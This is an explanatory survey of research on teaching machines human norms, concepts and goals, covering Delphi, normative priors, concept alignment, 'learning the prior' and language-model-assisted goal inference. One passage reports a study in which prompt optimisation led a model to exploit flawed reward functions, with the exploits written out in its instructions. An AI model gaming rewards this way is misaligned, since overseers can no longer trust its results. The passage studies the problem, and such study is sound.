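Knowing what someone intends is not enough to know whether others will mind. *Social Chemistry 101* (Forbes, Hwang and colleagues, 2020) collected 292,000 rules of thumb about acceptable behaviour, such as that it is rude to run a blender at 5am. Workers wrote the rules for 104,000 one-sentence situations taken from two Reddit forums about confessions and personal conflicts, the *Dear Abby* advice column and a collection of short stories. They wrote one to five rules for each situation, as if explaining the basics to a five-year-old.

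For the situation "Punching a friend who stole from me", the rules include these:

- It is unacceptable to injure a person.
- People should not steal from others.
- It is bad to betray a friend.
- It is OK to want to take revenge.

The rules concern different people and often conflict, as real social norms do. Forbes and colleagues also had workers label each rule and the action it judges on 12 attributes, including whether the action is legal, how much social pressure people feel about it and how many people would probably agree with the rule. A single score would mix these attributes together, even though an action can, for example, be morally neutral and still attract strong disapproval.

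The collection doesn't provide a way to weigh the rules against each other, so someone who has punched a thief gets four relevant rules but no overall judgement. *Towards Explaining Subjective Ground of Individuals on Social Media* (2022), which used the collection to study how individual Reddit users judge others, found that most of the situations it examined had few rules, all supporting the same side. It added opposing rules by reversing the judgements in existing ones, such as "it is okay". This gives a model both sides to choose from, but because the new rules were made by substitution, there may be nobody who holds them.

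### Delphi

Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2021), in *Delphi*, tried to build a model that could judge specific situations. They started from the view that abstract principles are easy to state but hard to apply. "Thou shalt not kill" has exceptions for self-defence and killing mosquitoes, and no short list of principles covers interrupting a meeting. So they combined Social Chemistry with four other datasets into the Commonsense Norm Bank, a collection of 1.7 million human judgements about everyday situations, and fine-tuned a pretrained language model on it. The resulting model, Delphi, can judge a described action in a few words, agree or disagree with a moral statement, and choose the more acceptable of two actions.

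Delphi's answers change with the details:

| Situation | Delphi's judgement |
|---|---|
| Not answering when your parents call | Rude |
| Not answering when the parents calling once abandoned you | Okay |
| Ignoring a call from the boss in working hours | Wrong |
| Ignoring a call from the boss in working hours while in a meeting | Okay |
| Feeding a neighbour's cat | Wrong |
| Feeding a neighbour's cat while the neighbour is on holiday | Good |

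Human judges accepted up to 92.1% of Delphi's answers, compared with 52.3% for GPT-3, a large language model of the time, when it received no examples. Jiang and colleagues concluded that language models cannot learn correct ethical norms from web text alone, and need a moral textbook written for machines.

Their own results make this conclusion doubtful. Carefully designed prompts raised GPT-3's score from 52.3% to 83.9%, closing about four fifths of its gap with Delphi. Prompting doesn't change a model's weights, so GPT-3 must already have learned much of what it needed from ordinary text. The Norm Bank was still useful, since Delphi's error rate was about half that of the best-prompted GPT-3, but it contributed much less than the comparison with 52.3% suggests.

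Delphi also made strange mistakes despite its 92.1% accuracy. One sample answer in the paper describes wearing pyjamas to a pyjama party as "expected" but classifies it as bad. Delphi also advised against driving a friend to the airport in the morning after being drunk the night before, which may be sensible or absurd depending on how much the driver drank and when.

Other failures were more serious. Jiang and colleagues tested Delphi for bias with statements based on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, and its answers generally stayed the same whichever group of people a statement mentioned. But members of the public who tried the model online found that it judged a white man walking towards them at night "okay" and a Black man doing the same "concerning". The test had covered formal rights rather than everyday situations like this one. Jiang and colleagues acknowledged biases against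 under-represented groups in their 2021 paper, and in their 2025 paper they again reported bias, along with limited awareness of other cultures.

In *A Word on Machine Ethics* (2021), Zeerak Talat and colleagues object to the project itself. Jiang and colleagues presented Delphi as *descriptive* ethics, the study of what people judge to be right or wrong, rather than *normative* ethics, the study of what actually is. Talat and colleagues reply that although a collection of judgements can be descriptive, a model that issues new ones creates and reinforces norms. They point out that the final stage of Jiang and colleagues' own plan for an ethical machine is called "Judge".

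The criticism is fair for Delphi as its makers presented it, because it gives users verdicts such as "It's wrong." It would matter less for a system that used the same predictions only as evidence about people. "Most American crowd workers would probably call this rude" is a factual claim that could help a robot guess why someone is annoyed. But even an accurate prediction doesn't show what a particular user wants. Someone may know that ignoring a parent's call seems rude and still want their phone to silence it.

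### A prior from a children's comic strip

Md Sultan Al Nahian, Mark Riedl and colleagues explicitly used a smaller collection of norms as a prior. *Learning Norms from Stories* (2019) uses *Goofus & Gallant*, an American comic strip that teaches children manners. Stories seldom state the norms they depend on, but in this strip Gallant behaves well and Goofus behaves badly, so the character's name labels each action as good or bad and nobody has to judge the actions separately.

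The researchers trained classifiers to decide whether a description of behaviour was *normative*, meaning it conformed to what society expects. They also tested the classifiers on descriptions from other tasks, without further training, to see whether what they had learned applied beyond the strip. They suggest that a strong prior of this kind might replace learning from demonstrations, but think it more likely to make such learning easier, particularly where good demonstrations are hard to get.

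*Training Value-Aligned Reinforcement Learning Agents Using a Normative Prior* (2021) used such a classifier to influence an agent's behaviour. The agent receives one reward for completing its task and a separate signal for following social norms, so the task's designer doesn't have to build those norms into the task reward. A method called policy shaping combines the two. In its simplest form, it multiplies the probabilities that the two sources assign to each action, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1.

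Suppose an agent has to fetch medicine from a pharmacy. The task reward favours taking it without paying, at 0.7, over queuing, at 0.3, because taking it is quicker. The classifier gives these actions 0.1 and 0.9. The products are 0.07 and 0.27, so after rescaling the agent queues with probability

0.27 / (0.07 + 0.27) ≈ 0.79

The classifier reversed the agent's preference, but the agent still had a reason to fetch the medicine. If the task reward had given 0.99 to taking the medicine, the agent would still have stolen it about 92% of the time. A strong enough incentive can outweigh this kind of prior, so the prior is a poor substitute for a firm prohibition.

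The team tested the method in three text-based worlds where agents could leave their task to help someone. The shaped agents still performed their tasks effectively, and people judged their behaviour more normative. The labels therefore changed what the agents did, which goes further than showing that a model can label good behaviour. But the team designed the worlds for this test, and a comic about sharing toys covers few of the situations adults face. An agent rewarded by a classifier may also learn to choose actions that the classifier misjudges.

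In a presentation included in *Artificial Intelligence/Operations Research Workshop 2 Report Out* (2023), Riedl distinguished normative alignment, which means biasing a system towards what a society expects, from aligning a machine with human values. Normative alignment is a more modest aim and easier to check, but societies have sometimes expected people to do terrible things.

### Uses in current systems

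Language models now learn many norms from ordinary text, and developers also train them on written specifications of how they should behave. Hand-written collections therefore have narrower uses than Lenat imagined.

Hand-written collections of common sense and social norms can serve as tests. Delphi's training data included ETHICS, a benchmark of moral judgements. According to *Towards an Atlas of Cultural Commonsense for Machine Reasoning* (2020), adding knowledge from ATOMIC improved a system's score on SocialIQA, a set of questions about social situations. ConceptNet can also help researchers study what a model has learned. *Knowledge graphs for empirical concept retrieval* (2024) uses it to assemble sets of related concepts, because lists written by a language model may be unreliable and hard to reproduce. ConceptNet's lists still need cleaning, which includes removing duplicates and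 phrases longer than three words.

The collections can also filter what a model produces or learns from. Riedl's presentation describes using a normative prior to fine-tune language models so that they avoid generating text about behaviour that breaks norms. Lenat and Marcus propose that Cyc could check a language model's claims and remove false statements from its training data. They also propose that Cyc could generate millions or billions of statements that are true by default, to train models on things too obvious for people to write down.

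These last ideas were proposals, and Lenat and Marcus acknowledged that Cyc would need to understand ordinary language much better before it could filter text. A language model might help with the translation, but the attempt they describe went badly. When they asked GPT-3 to translate a question about whether someone had touched a blue object in Paris on a certain day, it produced a version in which the date touched the object.

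A larger collection would have fewer gaps, but the number of possible situations grows faster than anyone can write rules for them. Ten yes-or-no details, such as whether the caller is a parent and whether the phone's owner is driving, give 1,024 versions of one ignored call. Cyc's defaults and Delphi's generalisations both avoid the need to write a rule for each version. Cyc needs somebody to anticipate the exceptions, while Delphi can guess at new ones but gives no reasons a person could check.

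Disagreement between cultures is harder to handle because most of these judgements come from similar people. Social Chemistry covers English-speaking North America, and the Norm Bank mainly covers the English-speaking United States. Forbes and colleagues give the example of greeting someone with a kiss on the cheek, which is ordinary in some cultures and unwelcome in others. Their label for how many people agree with a rule doesn't solve this, because it records a worker's guess about other people's opinions. A North American worker's guesses may be less accurate for people in Marseille or Seoul than for the neighbours. Cyc can keep a separate microtheory for each culture, but someone who knows the culture has to write it.

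## Training networks to generalise as people do

Nobody can write a rule for every situation in which someone ignores a phone call, and people rarely need such rules because they generalise from cases they know. People with similar concepts usually generalise in similar ways. If a network generalised as people do, its designers would not have to anticipate each case. Researchers have measured how people generalise in several narrow settings and trained networks to generalise the same way.

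### Concepts before preferences

*Concept Alignment* (Rane, Bruna and colleagues, 2024) argues that a machine has to share people's concepts before it can share their values. One of its examples is how young children understand liquids. If an adult pours equal amounts of juice into a short, wide glass and a tall, thin one, a young child will believe that the tall glass holds more, even after watching the pouring. Suppose the child wants to share juice fairly and fills both glasses to the same height. The child is right to want equal shares but judges them by height instead of volume, so whoever gets the thin glass gets less, and teaching the child more about fairness would not help.

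Using a word correctly is weak evidence of having the same concept as others who use it. Rane and colleagues mention an image classifier that had learned to apply the word "wolf" to the snow behind the wolves. They also recall the philosopher W. V. O. Quine's example of a linguist who hears someone say "gavagai" while pointing towards a rabbit. The word could mean a rabbit, a stage in a rabbit's life or an attached part of a rabbit, and the speaker's behaviour fits all three.

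Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023), in *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment*, worked out what this means for inverse reinforcement learning. In their example, Alice wants coffee and prefers a bakery to a fast-food restaurant. The bakery is in a courtyard that she can reach only through an unlocked building. She doesn't realise that the building is unlocked, so she goes to the restaurant. A learner that assumes she knows about the door will conclude that she prefers fast food. The remedy is to infer her reward function R and her picture of the world T̃ together from her route ζ:

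P(R, T̃ | ζ) ∝ P(ζ | R, T̃) × P(R, T̃)

They tested this on small mazes containing shortcuts that a walker might not notice. In the hardest case, a simulated walker preferred the pink goal but overlooked the shortcuts, so it could reach that goal in only one of three mazes. A learner that inferred only rewards concluded confidently that the walker preferred the other goal. The learner that inferred both got it right, as did 70 of 100 human participants. In the three easier cases, 98% or 99% of participants were right.

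The instructions told participants that walkers always choose their favourite goal if they think they can reach it, and that some walkers overlook the shortcuts. This gave participants the normative assumption they needed, but the experiment still shows that people can use such an assumption well.

It also supports a narrower claim than the one about sharing concepts: a machine needs to model the concepts people use, including mistaken ones, but doesn't have to adopt them all. The successful learner knew about the shortcuts and could also represent a walker who didn't. In the mazes, the researchers had listed the two possible pictures of the world in advance. They acknowledge that real settings have countless more features, so a machine also needs some way to know which concepts people are likely to use.

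### Sampling people's expectations one square at a time

Kumar, Correa and colleagues (2022), in *Using natural language and program abstractions to instill human inductive biases in machines*, measured what people expect of patterns on a four-by-four grid of red and white squares. There are 65,536 such patterns, too many to ask about individually, so the researchers covered one square of a grid and asked a participant what colour it should be if a very simple rule had produced the grid. The next participant received the completed grid with a different square covered, and so on. This is a version of Gibbs sampling, a statistical method that changes one part of an example at a time. After many rounds, a pattern's frequency reflects how probable people think it is.

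The researchers also needed grids that people would find less natural. They trained a small network to fill in covered squares on the human grids. It reached over 99% accuracy, and they then used it to generate new grids by the same procedure. The machine-made grids had similar statistics, including about as many red squares, but reflected the network's predictions instead of people's expectations.

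Both kinds of grid were used in a game in which the player uncovers squares, trying to find all the red ones while hitting few white ones. People did better on the human grids. But an agent trained by reinforcement learning on human grids did better on the machine-made ones, so training on samples from the human prior was not enough for the agent to learn that prior.

The researchers then gave the agent a second job during training, which was to predict a description of the hidden grid:

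total loss = game loss + c × error in predicting the description

The constant c sets how much the second job counts. Participants had written 9 to 12 descriptions of each of 500 human grids, and a language model turned these into lists of numbers for the agent to predict. For comparison, some agents instead predicted the colours of the squares, and others predicted template text that listed the position of every red square. Two more agents predicted numerical summaries from a system that writes short programs to draw the grids. One version of that system used only basic commands, while the other could turn repeated steps into new commands.

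| What the agent also predicted | Grids on which it did better |
|---|---|
| Nothing | Machine-made |
| Colours of the squares | No significant difference |
| Template text | Machine-made |
| Human descriptions | Human |
| Programs with basic commands only | No significant difference |
| Programs with new commands | Human |

The agent trained with human descriptions beat the original agent on human grids but did worse on machine-made ones. Better general performance can't explain that pattern. Kumar and colleagues attribute it to abstraction. A person can write "U shape" where the template lists every square, and the second drawing system created a command for the same shape.

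The method is expensive because people have to describe the examples. When designers specify the prior themselves, a computer can generate the examples. Carstens-Behrens and Fröhlich describe prior-fitted networks, which train on synthetic samples from a designed prior and then perform approximate Bayesian inference on real data. Nobody can generate samples of human expectations as cheaply. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that collecting enough descriptions could become prohibitively expensive in larger environments.

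### A prior over sentences

In *Human-like Few-Shot Learning via Bayesian Reasoning over Natural Language*, Ellis (2023) fitted a prior directly to people's judgements. One of his tests was the Number Game, in which players see a few numbers that belong to a hidden concept and rate how likely other numbers are to belong. After seeing 16, 8, 2 and 64, people are almost certain that the other powers of two belong.

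The likelihood alone does not explain this. If the examples come at random from a concept with n members, each has probability 1/n, ignoring a small allowance for errors.

| Concept | Members from 1 to 100 | Likelihood of the four examples |
|---|---|---|
| Even numbers | 50 | 1 in 6,250,000 |
| Powers of two, starting at 2 | 6 | 1 in 1,296 |
| The numbers 2, 8, 16 and 64 | 4 | 1 in 256 |

The last concept explains the examples about five times as well as powers of two does, but people don't generalise as if it were the right one, so they must give it a much lower prior.

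In Ellis's system, each hypothesis C is an English sentence. A language model proposes up to about a hundred sentences, and another translates each into a short program that checks which numbers fit. The prior is

p(C) ∝ exp(θ · φ(C))

where φ(C) is a list of 384 numbers that an existing language model uses to represent the sentence, and θ is a list of weights. Training adjusts θ until the system's final predictions match the proportion of people who accept each test number. People never have to describe the concepts they have in mind, which makes this cheaper than collecting descriptions.

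The fitted prior closely matched the Number Game ratings, although these came from only eight people. A larger test used 112 logical concepts about coloured shapes, such as "the largest blue one", and data from 1,596 people. The system explained 81% of the variation in their answers and came within 3% of their accuracy. GPT-4 alone matched people's answers much less closely, as did the system when it used an ordinary language model's probabilities as its prior.

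The prior also helped with concepts outside the original data. The system predicted that people would learn "shapes with the majority colour" after two batches of examples, and they did. For "shapes with the least common colour" it predicted four batches, and people needed three. Ellis limits his claims to abstract concepts like these and does not cover those that depend on perception, such as "dog".

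### Reshaping vision models with human similarity judgements

*Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels* (Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues, 2024; published in *Nature* in 2025) addresses a weakness in vision models, which are good at grouping breeds of dog but worse at broad distinctions, such as between animals and plants. These models represent each picture as a list of numbers, and pictures with similar lists count as similar. One model placed lizards near certain plants and fruit because the pictures had similar textures, colours or backgrounds.

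The researchers corrected this in four steps:

1. They took existing data in which people saw pictures of three objects and chose the odd one out. The data covered 1,854 objects.
2. They fitted a simple transformation, x′ = Wx + b, to the representations of a large vision model, so that its similarities matched people's choices and their uncertainty. This "teacher" predicted 61.7% of the choices. Guessing would give 33.3%, and disagreement between people limits any model to about 66.7%.
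3. The teacher sorted a large collection of photographs into clusters. The researchers repeatedly drew two photographs from one cluster and one from another, and recorded how similar the teacher rated each pair.
4. They fine-tuned other vision models to reproduce these ratings, with a penalty for moving far from their original weights.

To test the result, the researchers collected new odd-one-out judgements from 473 people. The table shows how often the models chose the same picture as the majority.

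| Type of comparison | Before | After | Average person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between broad categories | 36.1% to 57.4% | 65.7% to 68.6% | 61.9% |
| Within one category | 46.0% to 62.9% | 58.9% to 62.9% | 65.9% |
| Across a category boundary | 70.4% to 93.7% | Up to 93.2% | 89.2% |

The models improved most on broad categories, where they now agreed with the majority more often than a typical person did. Their uncertainty also became more like people's. On broad categories, its correlation with people's response times rose from at most 0.18 to about 0.5.

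The models also became better at ordinary recognition tasks. When they had to learn from one labelled picture per category, accuracy improved in 32 of 40 comparisons, and one model's score on pet photographs rose to 2.7 times its earlier value. On natural photographs that models tend to misclassify, accuracy rose by up to 9.5 percentage points. This is good evidence that human similarity judgements contain information that usual training misses. These tests only measured recognition, though, and a robot that recognises objects accurately can still act against what people want.

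### Whether human-like similarities help with values

*Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values* (Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths, 2023) tests whether human-like representations help a system learn human values. The learner has a fixed table of similarities between actions. It tries actions, receives scores from 0 to 100 based on human ratings, and uses the table to predict the scores of other actions.

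In a simplified case from their analysis, the learner knows the scores of two actions, which differ from the midpoint of 50 by y₁ and y₂. If their similarity to each other is c and a new action has similarity s to both, the predicted difference for the new action is

s(y₁ + y₂) / (1 + c)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that stealing a coin from a shopkeeper scores 10, collecting illegal items from the post office scores 20, and c is 0.6. The learner must predict the score for refusing to pay a taxi driver. It predicts 15 if its table gives this action a similarity of 0.8 to the other two, but about 41, which is only slightly bad, if the table gives 0.2. A learner with the second table is much more likely to cheat the driver, even though it has received the same feedback.

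The experiment used 50 actions that people had rated for similarity to one another and on ten qualities, including morality, honesty and loyalty. The learners used similarity tables from various language models, and the correlation between these tables and the human one ranged from 0.06 to 0.40. Each learner practised on 25 actions for 1,000 steps, then chose among the other 25 without further feedback.

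For morality, the correlation between having a more human-like table and earning a higher average score was 0.36 during practice and 0.63 on new actions. Across all ten qualities, the correlation ranged from 0.08 to 0.36 during practice. On new actions, it ranged from 0.23 to 0.63 for nine of the qualities. A more human-like table did not help with the tenth, an action's difficulty, perhaps because difficulty depends on the person.

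A more human-like table therefore helped more with generalising to new actions than with learning quickly. It also did not always make practice safer by the researchers' count of actions scoring below 50. For morality, learners with more human-like tables took slightly more of these actions. Wynn and colleagues found that most of them scored just below 50, and that the same learners took far fewer severely bad actions.

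Language models with more human-like tables might also be better in other ways, so the correlations alone don't prove that the similarities improved performance. In a further experiment, the researchers gradually moved each model's table towards the human one, and performance improved on every measure.

It is less clear how much this matters for modern chatbots. When Wynn and colleagues gave the task to nine language models directly, the correlation with average score fell to 0.1. Most averaged fewer than one immoral action in the whole learning process, so the task was too easy to show whether human-like similarities would help such models in harder cases. The scores were also averages from English-speaking internet users in the United States, so the systems were learning a group's typical view instead of one person's values.

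### Learning the prior

All these methods require people to judge examples that they can understand. Paul Christiano (2020), in *Learning the prior*, proposed a way to apply human judgement to data that nobody has time to read. The idea is to search for a text Z, containing background assumptions, that people find plausible and that also explains the data. People then use the text to make predictions about new cases. The search maximises

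log Prior(Z) + Σ log f(y | x, Z)

Prior(Z) is how probable people think the text Z is. The function f(y | x, Z) is the probability that a person who accepted Z would give to y, the correct answer for the example x. The sum runs over all the examples. Models learn to imitate people's judgements because people can't make so many themselves.

Beth Barnes explains the proposal with pictures of dogs in *Imitative Generalisation (AKA 'Learning the Prior')*. Every husky in the labelled photographs is on snow, but some in the new photographs are on grass. A network could classify all the labelled photographs correctly by learning that white pixels in the lower half of a picture mean "husky".

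Suppose people give a text describing huskies as fluffy, wolf-like dogs a prior of 0.2, and a text about white pixels a prior of 0.0001. Suppose also that each text leads a reader to give the correct label a probability of 0.95 on each of 100 photographs. With natural logarithms, the scores are:

| Text | Log prior | Fit to 100 photographs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huskies are large, fluffy and wolf-like | −1.6 | −5.1 | −6.7 |
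| White pixels below mean a husky | −9.2 | −5.1 | −14.3 |

The sensible text is selected. People read it and use it to label a random sample of the new photographs, including huskies on grass. A network then learns from this sample to label the rest. The network doesn't have to generalise from snow to grass, because people already did that when they labelled the sample.

The human prior has less influence as the data grow, because it counts once while every photograph adds to the fit. If the text about pixels raised the probability of the correct label to 0.99, it would overtake the sensible text after 185 photographs. The search would have to find a better text, for example one that describes the dogs and also mentions that these photographs were taken in winter. People would know to ignore the part about winter when they saw grass.

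Nobody has carried out the full proposal at scale, partly because such texts are hard to find. Gradient descent works on a network's weights but not on words. Some knowledge is also very hard to put into words. Barnes expects a text containing everything a vision model knows about images would be extremely long, and doubts that people could use written instructions about how proteins fold. She calls the idea "more of a research proposal than an algorithm".

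Christiano suggested that AI assistants could help people use a text too long to read, for example by debating what it implies. But he later wrote that a text able to compete with an ordinary network might have to look much like the network's weights. Barnes considers using a network directly, with notes explaining what each part does. People could then reject a supposed husky detector that responded only to snow, but the notes would have to be good enough for people to understand the whole computation. Even if this worked, the final network could still fail in cases too rare to appear in training. Christiano agreed that this problem needs a separate solution.

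More recent experiments have tried parts of the idea. *WorldLLM* (2025) describes a system that searches for written hypotheses to help a language model predict what will happen in a text game. Most of the hypotheses it found contained examples from the game, so they were closer to notes on specific cases than to a set of background assumptions. They greatly improved predictions but made the model worse at generalising.

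*BayesPrompt* (2026) examines searches for a prompt that makes a language model produce a particular output. These searches often find short strings of nonsense that work reliably. The paper attributes the nonsense to the lack of a prior term, since such searches score a prompt only on its effect, not on whether it is plausible language. This supports including Prior(Z) in the objective, although plausible language is a much weaker requirement than plausible assumptions about the world.

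The most similar working method stores what a system learns in its instructions. In *Prompt optimization makes misalignment legible*, one language model attempts tasks while another studies the results and rewrites the first model's instructions. The process keeps the versions that earn the most reward. The researchers used tasks whose reward functions could be exploited. According to a summary by MATS, a research training programme, the resulting instructions described the exploits in readable language. Deleting those passages improved the model's behaviour and kept the legitimate gains. A commenter on the post noticed the similarity to Barnes's version of the proposal. The main difference is that people review the text after the search, whereas Christiano wanted their judgement to guide the search.

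### Copying human mistakes

One objection is that a network trained to copy people will also generalise badly where they do, and the experiments confirm this. In one of Ellis's tests, the correct object had to be the largest of all and also blue. Many people apparently learned "the largest blue one" instead, and so did the system. When Ellis tuned the prior for accuracy, the system slightly outperformed people but predicted their answers less well. Kumar and colleagues' agent became worse at the grids that people find hard.

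Human concepts are also unsuitable for some tasks. Rane and colleagues point out that the Go program AlphaGo beat one of the world's best players with a move that he said no human would have made. Muttenthaler and colleagues acknowledge that human judgement has flaws and contradictions, and that matching it perfectly may not always be desirable.

The objection is weaker when the system's job is to work out what someone means. A person who has learned that a word means "the largest blue one" will use it that way, and a listener has to know this to fetch the right object. The system can keep its prediction of what a person will do separate from its own estimate of the facts. Alice's assistant should expect her to walk to the fast-food restaurant, and should also tell her that the building is unlocked.

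This separation is harder for values. The assistant can check whether a door is unlocked, but it has no similar way to check a moral rating. If the people who supply the ratings share a prejudice, a learner that matches them closely will learn the prejudice and still score well.

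## What language models learn about human goals from text

Researchers have to pay people for every rating and odd-one-out choice. But people have written an enormous amount about what they and others want, for their own reasons, in novels, complaints, recipes and advice columns. A model pretrained on this writing learns what people are likely to want, although its training objective only concerns words.

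### From the next word to a goal

During pretraining, a language model receives a passage and assigns a probability to every token (a word or part of one) that could come next. Its loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it assigned to the actual next token. Suppose a passage reads "Mina got up from the sofa and filled the kettle because she wanted", and the next word is "tea". A probability of 0.6 for "tea" gives a loss of about 0.5, while a probability of 0.01 gives a loss of about 4.6. Training reduces such losses over trillions of tokens, and the model comes to assign higher probabilities to words for the goals that people usually mention in each situation.

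These expectations can serve as a prior over goals. The same network can also complete "Mina wanted tea, so she", which gives a likelihood, the probability of an action if the person has a certain goal. One model can therefore provide both the prior and the likelihood for Bayes' rule.

What people write about is an imperfect guide to what they do. Someone crouching behind a tree in a thriller is probably hiding or spying, but someone doing so in a park may be tying a shoelace, which few people would write about. A language model has to infer the kind of situation from context.

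Armstrong, who had proved with Mindermann that behaviour alone cannot reveal a person's wishes, argues in *Large language models can provide normative assumptions* that text can supply the missing information. Stuart Russell had questioned how much the proof matters in practice, since it would be ridiculous to suppose that Garry Kasparov was trying to lose when he won a game against the chess computer Deep Blue in 1997. Armstrong agreed, but when he played chess against his young daughter, he had tried to lose without making it obvious and sometimes won by accident. An observer needs to know about world champions, prize money and small children to tell that Kasparov was trying to win and Armstrong was not.

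Armstrong gave GPT-3 two descriptions of Kasparov making the same weak queen move. In the first, Kasparov was playing Deep Blue for a $700,000 prize, and GPT-3 answered that he definitely wanted to win. In the second, he was playing his daughter, and GPT-3 answered that he probably cared more about her enjoying the game. This is more an illustration than a test, because the second description included most of the answer, namely that he was trying to encourage her.

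The theorem still holds, because treating what people write about each other's goals as mostly correct is a normative assumption. But this one assumption gives a machine many others that nobody has had to list. Armstrong cautions that a model may handle the phrase "human flourishing" well in text without connecting it to the right things in the world, and that nobody has defined such words for every future situation.

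A commenter on the post doubted that a language model should infer goals directly from behaviour, because sentences like "she did this, so she must want that" are rare and often wrong or incomplete. Descriptions of behaviour are easier to write. The commenter suggested having the model predict behaviour from a goal and then working backwards to the goal, as Bayes' rule does.

### Proposing goals and scoring them

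Earlier Bayesian models of goal inference needed a short list of possible goals, such as the two objects in the infant benchmark. Zhi-Xuan, Lunis and colleagues (2023), in *Language Models as Informative Goal Priors in a Bayesian Theory of Mind*, used language models to propose goals that suit the context and to say how probable each one is. A planning model then scores the goals against what the person does:

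P(goal | context, actions) ∝ P(goal | context) × P(actions | goal)

The language model supplies the first factor on the right and the planner supplies the second, usually by assuming Boltzmann rationality. In the experiments, language models gave more useful priors and proposals than a baseline without this knowledge.

The planner is needed because a goal that comes easily to mind may not fit the actions. Zhi-Xuan, Kang and colleagues (2024), in *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples*, studied this with a game in which players watch someone stack lettered blocks and guess the word. The available blocks could spell between 145 and 807 English words. Suppose the person puts "i" on top of "n" and "k", so "pink" is an obvious guess. Then the person puts "t" on top of the "p" block. The letters "ink" still suggest "pink", but spelling it would now mean taking the "t" off first, so the planner gives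 the word a low score.

In this study the proposals came from a small model of letter sequences instead of a large language model. Each proposed word received the weight

P(word, actions) / Q(word)

where Q is the probability of proposing it. Dividing by Q stops a word from gaining credit just because it is easy to think of. The combined method resembled the guesses of 100 participants slightly more than its rivals did, with an overlap of 0.33 to 0.36 on a scale where 1 means identical. Checking every possible word scored 0.31 and proposals alone scored 0.30 to 0.32. The closest match kept only two hypotheses at a time, and it shared people's tendency to stick with a misleading early guess.

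### One inference, worked through

Instructions are also evidence of what a person wants. *Inferring the Goals of Communicating Agents from Actions and Instructions* (Ying, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2023) describes a grid in which a person wants one of four coloured gems and a robot helps. In one scene, the person can walk straight to the green gem. The red gem is closer to a locked red door, and the yellow and blue gems are closer to a locked blue door. The person asks the robot, "Can you unlock the blue door for me?"

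Their model gives each gem a starting probability of 1/4. It plans the best route to each gem and identifies anything the robot would have to do along the way. It assumes that the person speaks with probability 0.95 if there is something to ask for and 0.05 if there isn't. GPT-3 then estimates the probability of the person's exact words, given what the robot has to do. The word probabilities in the table are invented for illustration.

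| Gem | Prior | The robot's task | Probability of speaking | Probability of these words | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow | 1/4 | Unlock the blue door | 0.95 | 0.1 | 49.6% |
| Blue | 1/4 | Unlock the blue door | 0.95 | 0.1 | 49.6% |
| Red | 1/4 | Unlock the red door | 0.95 | 0.001 | 0.5% |
| Green | 1/4 | None | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.3% |

One sentence nearly eliminates two of the gems, but the person's movements are needed to distinguish the other two. Suppose the yellow and blue gems are equally far away in opposite directions, and the person takes a step towards the blue one. Someone who wanted the yellow gem would have to walk back, adding two steps to the trip. With a penalty of 1 per step and the amount of randomness that Ying and colleagues used, the step is about 7.4 (e²) times as probable if the goal is blue as if it is yellow. That raises the probability of blue to about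 88%, and a second step raises it to about 98%.

Ying and colleagues compared the model with 120 people who watched 20 such scenes, half of them without the instructions. The correlation between the model's probabilities and people's average judgements was 0.965 with instructions and 0.925 without. At the start of a scene, people gave the correct gem an average probability of 0.51 with instructions and 0.23 without. The model gave it 0.64 and 0.25.

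This is a very good fit, but the researchers themselves listed the four goals and decided which actions to mention. The prior was uniform, so GPT-3 only evaluated the wording. The researchers also noticed that the inference could go wrong if the person stood still for a while.

Later systems use the language model for more of this work. In *Language-Informed Synthesis of Rational Agent Models* (Ying, Truong and colleagues, 2025), a model turns a description of the situation into planning code, including the possible goals and rules such as "two keys open one door". This removes much of the manual coding that the Bayesian model of the infant benchmark needed, although the scenes are still grids. *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning* (2025) describes a system that works with open-ended text. It generates 20 hypotheses about what a person named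 Alice prefers, estimates how probable various actions would be under each, and updates the probability of each hypothesis based on what she did.

*Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning* (Zhi-Xuan, Ying and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that uses the inferred goal to decide how to help. In the gem game and a simulated home, the system was more accurate and helpful than GPT-4V, a language model that also accepts images, and closely matched the judgements of human raters.

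### Why not let the language model do everything

Experiments so far support pairing a language model with a planner rather than simply asking the model what somebody wants. When Ying and colleagues had a language model write the planning code and then answer the questions without running the planner, its answers matched people's judgements significantly less well. Ying et al. (2023), in *The Neuro-Symbolic Inverse Planning Engine (NIPE)*, also found that a language model with a planner predicted human judgements better than a language model alone.

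In *Zero-Shot Goal Recognition with Large Language Models*, Gusmão, Oren and colleagues (2026) gave models a list of possible goals and some of the actions in a plan. The problems came from four kinds of puzzle, such as stacking blocks and delivering packages. They compared the models with a planning method that counts how many of the steps essential to each goal have already happened. The table gives the percentage of problems in which each system's highest-rated goals included the true one.

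| Share of the plan's actions shown | Planning method | GPT-4o | GPT-5.4 | GPT-OSS-20B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 44.8 | 44.3 | 47.3 | 67.3 |
| 30% | 59.4 | 31.9 | 37.1 | 68.5 |
| 50% | 69.0 | 36.4 | 45.5 | 76.7 |
| 70% | 87.4 | 37.5 | 55.0 | 85.6 |
| 100% | 98.8 | 44.8 | 78.5 | 96.9 |

GPT-4o did no better after seeing the whole plan than after seeing a tenth of it. Gusmão and colleagues conclude that it relied on prior knowledge and made little use of the evidence. GPT-5.4 did learn from the actions, but it still did much worse than the planning method.

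The early scores overstate how well the language models did. With 10% of the plan, GPT-5.4 gave its top rating to between four and five goals on average, while the planning method usually picked one. This helps to explain why GPT-5.4's score fell at 30%, where it picked only two. GPT-OSS-20B, a small model that anyone can download, nearly equalled the planning method once it had the full plan, so the results don't show that language models are incapable of this kind of inference.

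### When a speaker leaves something out

Unlike the puzzles, a person giving an instruction usually doesn't list the possible goals, and often omits details that seem obvious. In *When Contextual Inference Fails*, Bila, Naszádi and colleagues (2026) tested how models fill such gaps and whether they stop when doing so leads to mistakes.

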